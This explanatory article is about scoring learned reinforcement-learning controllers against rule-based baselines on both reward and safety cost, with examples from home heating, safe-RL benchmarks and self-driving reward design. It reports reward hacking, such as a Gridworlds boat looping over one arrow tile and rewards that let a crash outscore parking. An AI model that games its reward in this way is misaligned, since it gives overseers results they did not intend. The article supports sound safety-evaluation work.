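# Comparing learned reinforcement-learning controllers with rule-based baselines on reward and safety

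## What is being compared, and on which two scores

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results. Engineers use it to build controllers, which are programs that read measurements from equipment at regular intervals and decide what the equipment does next. Most equipment already has a controller designed by hand, often a very simple one, so the natural test of a learned controller is to run both on the same task. The comparison uses two scores, and a controller can do better on one and worse on the other. The first is the total reward, which training tries to raise. The second is how often, and how badly, the controller broke the limits it had to keep, such as a minimum room temperature.

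### A heat pump and a temperature band

*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) simulates a 192-square-metre home in Brussels with floor heating, a 15-kilowatt heat pump and no cooling. Every 15 minutes the controller sets the heat pump's compressor to a value between 0 (off) and 1 (full power). It should keep the room temperature inside a band centred on 22.5 °C, and use as little electricity as possible while doing so. Depending on the test, the band extends 0.5 to 3 °C to either side when the family of five is at home, and 3 to 10 °C when the house is empty.

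The *state* of this problem is everything that affects what happens next: the air temperature, the heat stored in the walls and floor, the weather, and the people at home. No controller observes all of it. The learned controllers in this study receive 27 numbers, including the distance from the current temperature to each edge of the band, the time of day, the previous compressor setting, and forecasts of the weather and the band up to 12 hours ahead. The *action* is the compressor setting. A *policy*, or controller, is the rule that maps observations to an action at each step, so a wall thermostat has a policy just as a neural network does.

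The *reward* is the score for one step. For the heat pump it could be minus the electricity used in that quarter of an hour. On its own that reward would favour leaving the heating off all winter, so designers usually also subtract the size of any temperature violation, multiplied by a number called the penalty weight. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish:

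$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

A two-week test in steps of 15 minutes has $T = 1{,}344$ steps, and the return squeezes all of them into one number.

Training algorithms usually use a discounted sum, in which a reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) includes this factor in its definition of return. The plain sum is easier to read when reporting a finished test, because a kilowatt-hour on the last day counts the same as one on the first.

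Training is trial and error on a large scale. The algorithms that Liebeskind and colleagues use train two neural networks. The actor turns the 27 observed numbers into a compressor setting, and the critic estimates the return from a given setting in a given situation. The program runs the actor in a simulated house, with some randomness so that it tries new actions, and stores the results. It then corrects the critic using the rewards received, shifts the actor towards actions with higher estimated returns, and repeats the process. Each training run takes 1.2 million steps of 15 minutes, or about 34 years of simulated time, spread over 128 houses simulated at once. Training normally happens in simulation because, as Manjavacas and colleagues explain, real buildings cannot supply data at that rate. The policy that they installed in an occupied house did no further learning there, so comparing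 it with a rule-based baseline means comparing two fixed rules, even though one was learned.

### The hand-designed rules

A rule-based baseline is a hand-designed controller that serves as the point of comparison. The plainest is a threshold rule. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning control, write it as follows, with $T_t$ for the room temperature, $T_{sp}$ for the setpoint (the target) and $\delta$ for a gap below it:

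$$u_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } T_t \le T_{sp} - \delta \\ 0 & \text{if } T_t \ge T_{sp} \\ u_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The heating turns on when the temperature falls below the gap, turns off at the setpoint, and stays as it was in between. A narrower gap keeps the room temperature steadier, but the equipment switches more often and wears out sooner.

A schedule changes the setpoint according to the time of day. One facility in the review has a setpoint of 21 °C from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. and about 15.6 °C otherwise. A schedule only supplies the target, so it needs another rule to reach it.

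Equipment that can run at part power allows something finer. A proportional controller sets its output according to the error $e_t$, the setpoint minus the measured temperature. This has a known flaw: some error must remain, because otherwise nothing would call for the extra heat. In a simulation by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, a 3-degree drop in the outdoor temperature left the room permanently a third of a degree too cold. An integral term removes the offset by adding up the error for as long as it lasts, and a derivative term reacts to how fast the error is changing. All three together make a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller:

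$$u_t = K_P\, e_t \;+\; K_I \sum_{j=0}^{t} e_j\,\Delta t \;+\; K_D\, \frac{e_t - e_{t-1}}{\Delta t}$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the length of a step, and the designer chooses the three gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$, which set how strongly each term acts. Without the derivative term it is a PI controller, which is the usual choice in buildings. Rooms respond slowly, and the derivative term adds little benefit while making tuning harder, so many loops labelled "PID" have it switched off. The term "rule-based baseline" covers controllers of very different quality. In the same simulation, the threshold rule let the temperature swing by about 1.7 degrees from peak to trough, while the PI controller strayed by at most about 0.19 degrees after the cold snap.

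The baseline in the Brussels house is a PI controller that uses no forecast. Its setpoint is 0.2 degrees above the current lower edge of the band. On a weekday evening, the band tightens at around 20:00 and the setpoint jumps, but the floor needs time to warm up. A controller that starts heating earlier can avoid the resulting violation. A learned controller can do this because the 27 numbers it receives include forecasts.

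### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) also looks ahead, but without reinforcement learning. It needs a model of the building, which here consists of five temperatures, such as those of the air, walls and floor, and the heat flows between them. Every 15 minutes, the controller estimates the current temperatures, takes a weather forecast, and searches for the sequence of 96 compressor settings with the best predicted result over the next 24 hours. It then applies only the first setting.

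MPC is a third kind of comparator. It chooses actions by solving an optimisation problem at every step, rather than by following a preset threshold rule or learning through trial and error. Because it pursues the same objective as the learned controller, it helps show where an advantage comes from. If a learned controller beats a PI loop but only equals MPC, the advantage probably comes from planning ahead, which both methods can provide in that building. MPC is limited by the quality of its model and forecasts, and it must keep solving optimisation problems while running, whereas a trained policy needs very little computation. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) also treats the three separately, comparing several reinforcement-learning algorithms with MPC and a PI controller.

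### Safety cost and the constrained problem

*Safety cost* is a per-step measure of constraint violation, recorded separately from the reward. It has nothing to do with money or energy. In the heating example, with $L_t$ and $U_t$ for the lower and upper edges of the band, it is the number of degrees by which the room lies outside:

$$c_t = \max(0,\, L_t - T_t) + \max(0,\, T_t - U_t)$$

The safety score is the number of degrees by which the room is outside the temperature band at each step, multiplied by the length of the step and summed, in kelvin-hours. A room that is one degree outside the band for one hour every day accumulates seven kelvin-hours in a week. "Safety" is a strong word for keeping a living room warm, but the same calculation applies to a minimum glucose level in a patient with an insulin pump.

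A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical form of a control problem: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a safety cost and a limit $d$ that a person chooses. The task is then to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$$

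The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over random factors such as the weather and the starting temperature. Because the limit applies to this average, a controller can satisfy it while breaking the temperature band at many steps. If $d$ is 7 kelvin-hours a week, two very different controllers can satisfy the constraint. One lets the room fall a degree below the band for an hour each day. The other stays within the band for nine weeks out of ten, then leaves the room seven degrees too cold for ten hours in the tenth. Both average 7 kelvin-hours a week.

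*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists stricter versions. Some constraints apply at each step, and others require the total to stay under the limit with at least a given probability. If that probability were 95%, the controller with one terrible week in ten would fail.

Setting $d$ to zero closes the gap in theory, because safety cost is never negative and so can average zero only if violations practically never happen. Liebeskind and colleagues train their constrained learners this way. But an episode may begin with the room outside the band, and a house without cooling cannot lower its temperature on a warm afternoon, so no controller can meet the condition and the learner can only try to get close. They also discount the safety cost during training by a factor of 0.99 per step, which gives a violation one day ahead about 38% of the weight of a violation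 now. For both reasons, constrained training is weak evidence that a controller is safe, and a tester should measure undiscounted safety cost on test runs.

### How separate scoring developed

The constrained form is older than deep learning. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Altman (1999) set out a unified theory for a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller optimises one objective and keeps the others within set limits. For problems with finitely many states, Altman showed how to find the best policy by solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem with well-understood solution methods.

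AI safety researchers arrived at a second score for a different reason. They worried that the reward itself might be wrong. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small puzzles on grids of at most ten by ten cells. Each puzzle has a reward function, which the learning program receives, and a performance function, which is hidden from the program and represents what the designer actually wanted. In the boat race, the program earns 3 points whenever its boat enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. The designers wanted the boat to complete laps, but the program can earn just as much by moving it back and forth over one arrow tile. The performance function gives nothing for this because it measures net progress round the track. In another puzzle, pushing a box into a corner from which it cannot be moved back does not change the reward but takes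 10 points off the performance score.

Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement-learning algorithms on these boards. With some tuning, both collected the visible reward quite well, but both did poorly on the hidden function wherever the two functions differed. The researchers grant that scoring a program on something it never observes can look unfair, but reply that real tasks are likely to put programs in the same position. The hidden function is also an imperfect way to compare controllers because it combines task performance and safety in one score. A program that does nothing, and harms nothing, can score below one that reaches the goal unsafely. The hidden score is more accurate overall than the visible reward, but it does not isolate safety. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) still uses the boards to test language models, and reports the visible and hidden scores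 separately.

In OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), simulated robots drive to a goal, press buttons or push a box among obstacles, and the software returns a reward and a separate safety cost at every step. By default the cost is 1 if the robot has done something unsafe and 0 if not. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, argues against folding safety into a single reward, because a designer cannot work out beforehand which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the program learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the program may learn nothing.

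The results cover 18 environments. The figures below are relative to PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. "Violation" means average safety cost above the limit. PPO and TRPO trained on reward alone, while the other three algorithms also had to satisfy the limit.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 |
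| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 |

The algorithm with the highest return also has the largest safety violation, which is unsurprising because its reward contained no information about the hazards. In the bottom two rows, however, the algorithm with the higher return has the smaller violation. A high return need not come at the expense of safety, and readers need the second column to see whether it did. The table includes no hand-designed controller, so it can't be used to judge how any of the five algorithms would compare with a sensible rule. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended the suite, keeping reward and safety cost separate.

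Heating in a real house shows why the separation matters when there is a baseline. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) compares MPC and a learned controller with a constant setpoint. The learned controller saved energy partly by raising the setpoint in two stages in the morning, which stayed within the heat pump's capacity and avoided the backup heater. It also saved energy by keeping the house cooler. Most people would call the staged increase an improvement in control, but keeping the house cooler is at least partly a decision to deliver less heat. An electricity meter records both as lower consumption. If a learned controller has the higher return, what can we conclude about whether it is the better controller?

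## How a weighted sum lets performance pay for violations

Designers of building controllers usually combine energy use and discomfort in one weighted sum, and they often choose the weight by trial and error. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies in which 68 reward structures had weights chosen this way. Under such a reward, a higher return doesn't necessarily mean fewer violations, because a controller's energy savings can outweigh its extra violations at the chosen weight.

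### The break-even weight

Let $R$ be the resources a controller uses over an episode, such as electricity, and let $V$ be its total violation, meaning the safety cost summed over all steps. With a penalty weight $w$, the return is

$$G = -R - wV$$

Controller A has a higher return than controller B when $-R_A - wV_A > -R_B - wV_B$. Rearranging gives

$$R_B - R_A > w\,(V_A - V_B)$$

The left side is what A saves, and the right side is the charge for its extra violations. If A uses less but violates more, the two returns are equal at the *break-even weight*

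$$w^* = \frac{R_B - R_A}{V_A - V_B}$$

A ranks first at weights below $w^*$ and B at weights above it. If A is better on both reward and safety, $w^*$ is negative, so no penalty weight can put B ahead.

The penalty weight $w$ is therefore the amount of resource use that counts as equal to one unit of violation. A limit on violations would rule out any controller that broke it, however much that controller saved, but a weighted sum has no such cut-off. Resource use cannot fall below zero, so A can save at most everything B uses, $R_B$. A can then have up to $R_B / w$ more units of violation than B and still score better.

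Leaving violations out of the reward sets $w$ to zero, and the test becomes $R_A < R_B$. Even a small positive weight lets a large enough amount of violation outweigh the energy saving, but with a weight of zero, a controller that saves a single watt-hour ranks higher however badly it violates the room's limits. It may still respect the limits if the behaviour that uses the least energy happens to be safe, but its return doesn't show whether it does. A tester can add a penalty afterwards only if someone recorded the violations separately.

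### Twelve weights for one house

The Brussels house with the heat pump shows how much the weight can matter. It is a test case from BOPTEST, a public set of detailed building simulations for comparing controllers. Liebeskind and colleagues tested the PI baseline, MPC and two learning algorithms on it, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). SAC picks its settings partly at random during training, and its training objective includes a bonus for keeping them varied. DDPG picks one setting and adds random noise to it.

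The researchers trained each algorithm at twelve penalty weights from 0.02 to 2, each about 1.5 times the previous one, and ran MPC at the same weights. They also built versions, described in the section on Lagrangian training below, that treat the temperature band as a constraint. For each learned configuration, they trained five policies with different seeds. The reported results are averages over three 14-day test periods not used for training or tuning. The researchers excluded two other test periods because they fell in summer, when the house needs almost no heating.

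Their score for an episode is

$$48E + wC$$

where $E$ is electricity use in kilowatt-hours per square metre and $C$ is the total violation in kelvin-hours. The 48 comes from dividing the electricity by a reference use of 0.5 kWh per square metre per day and multiplying by 24 hours. Apart from a constant factor, the score is the undiscounted return with its sign reversed, so lower is better. For a floor area of 192 square metres, a weight of $w$ values one kelvin-hour of violation at $4w$ kilowatt-hours. That is 0.08 kWh at the lowest weight in the study and 8 kWh at the highest.

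In the table below, the first column gives the weight used in training or planning. The last three columns give scores for the same results at three weights, calculated from the published averages.

| Controller | E | C | Score at w = 0.02 | Score at w = 0.2 | Score at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never heating | 0 | 2,390 | 48 | 478 | 4,780 |
| PI baseline | 2.50 | 59.06 | 121 | 132 | 238 |
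| MPC, w = 2 | 2.16 | 6.47 | 104 | 105 | 117 |
| SAC, w = 2 | 2.11 | 13.06 | 102 | 104 | 127 |
| DDPG, w = 2 | 2.13 | 14.29 | 103 | 105 | 131 |
| SAC, w = 100 | 3.10 | 3.80 | 149 | 150 | 156 |
| DDPG, w = 100 | 2.83 | 5.17 | 136 | 137 | 146 |
| Constrained MPC | 2.30 | 4.34 | 110 | 111 | 119 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 2.81 | 7.49 | 135 | 136 | 150 |
| Primal-dual DDPG | 2.76 | 12.65 | 133 | 135 | 158 |

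At a weight of 0.02, the best controller in the table is the one that never heats. Its 2,390 kelvin-hours, spread over 336 hours, mean that the house was about seven degrees outside the band on average. The PI baseline kept the house far closer to the band, but its electricity alone adds 120 to its score. The break-even weight between the two is

$$w^* = \frac{48 \times 2.50 - 0}{2{,}390 - 59.06} \approx 0.05$$

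Below that weight, the cold house gets the better score. At a weight of 0.02, a controller that used no electricity could leave the house an average of 18 degrees outside the band over the fortnight and still score about the same as the baseline.

At the lowest weights, the weighted controllers did leave the heating off. Poor training is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers ran a separate 128-trial search for each algorithm and weight and picked the settings that did best on that weight's own sum. The learned controllers began to heat at lower weights than MPC did. At a weight of 0.07, MPC still left the heating off, scoring about 168, when the PI baseline would have scored 124. Liebeskind and colleagues point out that MPC plans only 24 hours ahead and assigns no value to the state of the house at the end of the plan, so it ignores any later benefit of heating.

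As the weight increased from about 0.05 to 0.4, electricity use rose and violations fell, both steeply. From 0.375 to 2, violations fell by a factor of about seven, while electricity use rose by only 5% for one learning algorithm and 9% for the other. At weights of 0.866 and above, all the weighted controllers violated the band less than the baseline did.

At a weight of 2, the first two rows swap places. SAC beats the baseline on both scores, and would at any weight, because it used 16% less electricity and had 78% less violation. Half of the baseline's violation fell within two hours of a change in the band, so some of SAC's advantage comes from having forecasts, which the baseline lacks.

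In other pairs in the table, electricity use and violation conflict. SAC-Lagrangian used 12% more electricity than the baseline and had 87% less violation. The break-even weight is about 0.29, so at a weight of 0.2 the baseline gets the better score, 132 against 136. Someone who looked only at the weighted score would reject the learned controller, even though it is much safer.

The ranking of SAC and MPC, both at a weight of 2, also reverses with the weight used to score them. SAC used slightly less electricity but had twice the violation, so it ranks ahead of MPC only when the scoring weight is below about 0.36. That threshold is rough because the standard deviation of SAC's violation over the five training seeds was 5.9 kelvin-hours, nearly as large as the 6.6 kelvin-hour gap in violation between the two controllers.

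### How large a weight is large enough

A large enough weight $w$ can remove the controller's incentive to violate a constraint. Suppose each unit of violation saves $s$ units of resource, so the controller chooses the amount of violation $V$ to minimise $-sV + wV$. The best choice is no violation if $w$ is greater than $s$, and as much violation as possible if $w$ is smaller. The threshold $s$ is called the *shadow price* of the constraint, meaning the extra resource use needed to remove one more unit of violation.

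The shape of the penalty matters as well as its size. If the designer squares the violation, the controller minimises $-sV + wV^2$, and the best choice is $V = s/(2w)$, which shrinks as the weight grows but never reaches zero. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained reinforcement learning, notes more generally that smooth penalties such as squares typically enforce a constraint exactly only as the weight goes to infinity, and that other penalties do so at a finite weight only under extra conditions. Very large weights can also make the training signal noisier and the policy too cautious.

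Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, estimated a shadow price in the Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition in which a single controller has to run the heating and ventilation of commercial buildings it has not seen before. The score is a weighted sum of comfort loss (0.6), energy spending (0.2) and carbon emissions (0.2), and lower is better. The researchers compared two forms of MPC that share a model and a solver. The strict form keeps every predicted temperature inside its band whenever possible. The penalised form may let temperatures leave the band, with a penalty proportional to the deviation.

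With a high penalty, the two forms behaved almost identically on the 30 training scenarios. The researchers then cut the penalty from 10,000 to 3,000 watts per degree for each building zone. The energy and carbon part of the score fell by 0.22 thousandths of a point per step, while unweighted comfort loss rose by 1.47 thousandths. The high- and low-penalty controllers would therefore break even at a comfort weight of about 0.15 (0.22 / 1.47). The challenge weights comfort at 0.6, four times as much, so the energy and carbon savings don't make up for letting the temperature drift.

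Chen and colleagues then rescored the same runs with lower weights on comfort, so the controllers' behaviour did not change. At a weight of 0.06, the controller with the 3,000 penalty beat the strict one by 1.8%. At 0.006, a controller with a penalty of only 1,000 won by 28%, although its comfort loss was more than 800 times that of the strict controller.

A weight that works in one building may also fail in another. The 10,000 penalty performed best on the training scenarios, beating the strict form by 0.2%. On 48 new buildings it was 3.9% worse than the strict form, and in Phoenix 11.6% worse, while in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore it made no difference. The 3,000 penalty gave a score nearly five times as bad as the strict form on the new buildings. The shadow price depends on the building and the climate, so a weight tuned on a few buildings may not be high enough elsewhere.

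The threshold describes the best possible policy for a given weight, but a learned controller's training may not find that policy. Chen and colleagues trained PPO on the challenge's own score, with its comfort weight four times the estimated shadow price, and PPO never learned to keep the temperatures in their bands. Its average comfort loss was 0.010 points per step after 1.2 million training steps and 0.021 after 3 million. The researchers suspect the cause is the single reward for the whole building, which dilutes the effect of a violation in any one zone, but they did not test this.

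### What Lagrangian training does

Lagrangian training replaces the fixed weight with a number that the program adjusts as it learns. This number, the multiplier $\lambda$, changes according to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_c - d),\; 0,\; \lambda_{\max}\big)$$

Here $\hat{J}_c$ is the program's current estimate of the expected total safety cost, $d$ is the limit, and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. The clip keeps the result between zero and a maximum. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the estimate is above the limit, so violations are penalized more heavily, and falls when the estimate is below it. Between adjustments, the policy trains on an ordinary weighted sum with $\lambda$ as the penalty weight. Ideally, the multiplier settles at the value where the policy just meets the limit.

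Liebeskind and colleagues set the limit to zero, which no controller can meet in this house. The term in brackets therefore never lowered the multiplier, which rose to its maximum of 100 in all ten runs. From then on, the "constrained" learners trained on a weighted sum with a fixed weight of 100, fifty times the largest weight in the main sweep.

SAC-Lagrangian still left 7.5 kelvin-hours of violation, and primal-dual DDPG left 12.7. About half of SAC-Lagrangian's violation and about 70% of primal-dual DDPG's were avoidable in this house, because ordinary SAC with a fixed weight of 100 left only 3.8 kelvin-hours over the same test periods. Both constrained learners also did worse on both scores than the constrained MPC, which left 4.3 kelvin-hours even with a penalty weight of 1,000, high enough to act as a true constraint within its model.

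A small positive limit would allow the multiplier to settle, but it would also permit some total violation, whereas the original task required the controller to stay in the band at every step. Chen and colleagues used a positive limit for a Lagrangian version of PPO, but the multiplier kept rising, to 50 in one run and 61 in the other. Comfort loss during training fell below the limit only when the simulated building was almost empty. After 3 million steps, this version had the best overall score of the three learned controllers they compared, but its comfort loss on test scenarios was still several times the limit.

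Fixed weights and Lagrangian multipliers share another weakness, which *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) describes. Some good compromises are never the best choice at any weight. Take three controllers with these weekly results:

| Controller | Resource use | Violations | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 0 | $10$ |
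| Middle | 8 | 5 | $8 + 5w$ |
| Frugal | 4 | 10 | $4 + 10w$ |

The middle controller beats the careful one only if $w$ is below 0.4, and it beats the frugal one only if $w$ is above 0.8. No weight satisfies both conditions, although neither rival is better on both counts. A sweep of weights finds only results on the convex hull, the outer edge formed by straight lines between the best results. Tossing a coin each week to choose between the careful and the frugal controller would average 7 units of resource and 5 violations, a better average than the middle controller's, but about half of all weeks would have ten violations. People who want a steady compromise may therefore never get one by adjusting the weight.

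### Policies trained on reward alone

Benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning usually include a policy trained with no information about safety cost, which shows what happens when that cost has a weight of zero. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents eight tasks for simulated robots, each at three levels of difficulty. The total safety cost should stay below 25 per episode. The researchers trained PPO on reward alone, with ten seeds per task. Its average safety cost exceeded the limit in 21 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, and reached 1,245 in the worst case. In at least two of the three exceptions, the limit was loose enough that every method the researchers tracked stayed within it throughout training.

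In one task, a small robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. In an episode plotted by the researchers, PPO drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. CRPO, an algorithm that switches to reducing safety cost whenever it is over the limit, steered around most of the hazards and reached 31. On average, PPO earned a reward of 36.6 with a safety cost of 100.4, and CRPO earned 33.2 with 24.8. With reward in place of savings, the break-even weight is $3.4 / 75.6$, or about 0.045 reward points per unit of safety cost. CRPO has the higher weighted score at any weight above that.

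Ignoring safety did not always bring the most reward, either. At the next level of the same task, PPO earned a reward of 30.0 with a safety cost of 97.3, while FOCOPS, another constrained algorithm, earned 73.3 with a safety cost of 24.6. FOCOPS did better on both measures, which is hard to explain as a trade-off and suggests that PPO had not found the best policy even for its own reward.

Tomilin and colleagues also trained a version of PPO that subtracts the safety cost from the reward with a weight of 1. It stayed under the safety-cost limit in 12 of the 24 combinations. On the middle level of a task in which the robot pushes a block, it had a reward of 40.1 and a safety cost of 333, for a weighted total of about −293. FOCOPS had almost the same reward but a safety cost of 24.6, for a total of about +16. The weight was therefore high enough to favour the safer behaviour, but the penalised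 PPO did not learn it, much as happened with the PPO controller in the Smart Buildings Challenge.

The same pattern appeared earlier in *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which reported results for four algorithms trained on reward alone, over 14 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. None met the limit of 25 on any task. The Lagrangian version of PPO did much better, but its average still exceeded the limit on six tasks.

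The benchmark designers deliberately built tasks in which the quickest way to earn reward is unsafe, since a task without that conflict would not test a safe learning method. These figures therefore do not measure how often the problem arises on ordinary equipment, but they do show that high reward gives little assurance of safety when such a conflict exists.

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) shows that violating safety constraints can add very little reward. It uses six tasks built on the video game Doom, where the policy sees only the screen. In one, the player must reach the bottom of a cave. PPO jumped straight down, earning a reward of 243 with a safety cost of 476 from the falls. PPOPID, which adjusts a Lagrangian multiplier with a PID rule, took the winding path and earned 232 with a safety cost of 44, or 5% less reward and 91% less damage. But in a task about hitting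 moving targets without harming bystanders, PPOPID earned 45% less reward than PPO.

The researchers also subtracted the safety cost from the reward, using weights from 0.1 to 2. Both reward and safety cost generally fell as the weight rose, and in three of the six tasks the highest weight produced a policy that earned almost no reward.

None of these benchmarks includes a hand-designed controller, but the Doom tasks have a human player for comparison. At the easiest level, the human earned more reward than PPO on four of the six tasks, with a lower safety cost on all four. On a course of platforms above lava, for example, the human collected 57 items and lost 46 health points, while PPO collected 52 and lost 173. The human had a wider set of controls, which makes the comparison slightly uneven, but PPO's extra damage did not come with a higher score.

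## Checking what risk the reward function accepts

A tester can usually work out by hand how much risk a reward function accepts, before running any controller. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) describe eight checks for reward functions and apply them to published rewards for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and studied ten closely. Only one of the ten fully stated its reward function, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode, so they often wrote to the researchers. The calculations below require those four details and the time limit.

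### Whether a crash can outscore a parked car

The simplest check compares the returns of two episodes. In one, the car stays parked until time runs out. In the other, it drives well for half the route and then crashes. Almost everyone would prefer the first. Knox and colleagues could calculate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

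The usual cause is that the controller earns points for progress at every step but loses a fixed number only once for a crash. In a system that Liang and colleagues published in 2018, driving at 60 km/h earns 60 points every tenth of a second, and hitting another vehicle deducts 100, which the car earns back in less than a fifth of a second. A car that drives half of a one-kilometre route at that speed and then crashes scores 16,900 points, even after losing another 1,000 for one second in the oncoming lane, while a parked car scores zero.

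Heavy penalties for waiting have the same effect. A 2020 reward function by Wang and colleagues, with a target speed of 60 km/h, deducts about 10 points for each second the car stands still and 50 for a crash, so it penalizes a five-second wait about as much as a crash. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) notes that when an obstacle blocks the road, the car may get a higher return by driving into it than by waiting.

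### The indifference point

A reward that passes this test ranks a certain crash below staying put, but a real drive only carries some chance of a crash. Suppose a drive succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes. The *indifference point* is the value of $p$ at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G_{\text{idle}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

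Rearranging gives the number of successful drives per crash:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{idle}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{idle}}}$$

The numerator of the right-hand fraction is what a crash loses compared with parking, and the denominator is what a success gains. Knox and colleagues convert the result to a distance by counting a full route for each success and half a route for each crash. For a route of length $L$, the distance per collision is $\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right)L$.

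In their example, a crash returns −10, parking −5 and a success 10. Compared with parking, a crash loses 5 points and a success gains 15, so $p$ is 0.25, or one success for every three crashes. On a one-kilometre route, that is about 0.83 km per collision. A car that crashed slightly less often would score better than one that stayed parked.

The table shows the same calculation for the two published rewards that passed the ordering test. Isele and colleagues (2018) trained a car to cross intersections, and *LeTS-Drive* (Cai and colleagues, 2019) trained one to drive through crowds.

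| Reward | Crash | Parked | Success | Successes per crash | Route (km) | Km per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | −10 | −5 | 10 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 25.1 | 0.04 | 1.02 |

Knox and colleagues report a crash return of −515.71 for LeTS-Drive, which omits the part of the penalty that grows with speed. Their final figure of 1.02 km follows from a crash return of −2,342.

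For comparison, they estimated how often a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver crashes by multiplying the age group's rate of police-reported collisions by 37. Even the strictest of the nine rewards, LeTS-Drive, still favoured driving over parking at about 2,000 times that crash rate. The human estimate is rough and leaves out unreported collisions, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, but these problems are unlikely to explain a 2,000-fold difference.

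The result also depends on settings outside the reward function. In LeTS-Drive, a parked car loses 0.1 points at each of the 1,200 steps before the time limit. If the limit were four minutes instead of two, a parked car's return would be −240, and the required distance per collision would fall from 1.02 km to 0.42 km.

More recent rewards can be just as tolerant. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a car 1 point for reaching its goal and takes away 0.75 for a collision. A parked car scores 0, so the reward passes the ordering test, but its indifference point is three successes for every four crashes. The episode also continues after a collision, so a car can hit something, carry on to its goal and score 0.25 points more than the parked car.

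In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) draw the collision weight at random between 0 and 1 and give it to the controller as an input, so that the simulated drivers vary. At a weight of 0.1, a collision at 10 metres per second reduces the reward by 0.2 points, less than the 0.25 points gained by reaching one waypoint. The controller's indifference point depends on the weight, so a test report should include the weight used.

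A tester can also extend the ordering test to many pairs of outcomes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) measures how well a reward's ranking matches a person's, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). In a study with 11 practitioners, they picked rewards that trained good policies 41% more often when they saw this score.

A high score can still hide an important disagreement. In one of their examples, a successful trip returns 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, so it ranks above the parked car. Someone who preferred the parked car, but agreed with the rest of the ranking, would disagree on only one of the six pairs, for a score of 0.67.

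### When failing early brings a higher return

If the reward is negative at every step and failures end the episode, a controller can score higher by failing early. At −1 per step, an episode of 1,000 steps returns −1,000, while one that ends in failure at step 10 returns −10. Rewards based on energy use or distance from a target are often negative at every step, so they can have this fault.

The standard remedy is a termination penalty, a large deduction for ending the episode through failure. It must exceed the losses the controller avoids by stopping. If a typical step loses $\ell$ points and the discount factor is $\gamma$, those losses add up to at most about $\ell/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\,\ell$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, deduct 100,000 points when a simulated patient's glucose reaches an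 extreme level. When adapting a trained controller to a new patient, they instead add 100 points to every step, which makes continuing worthwhile.

The same fault can distort a finished comparison. If a learned controller trips a safety cut-out at noon, its energy total stops rising then, while the baseline's keeps rising until midnight. The tester should add an amount for the remaining hours to the failed run's total, or report the run separately as a failure.

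### The objection that the car will learn not to move

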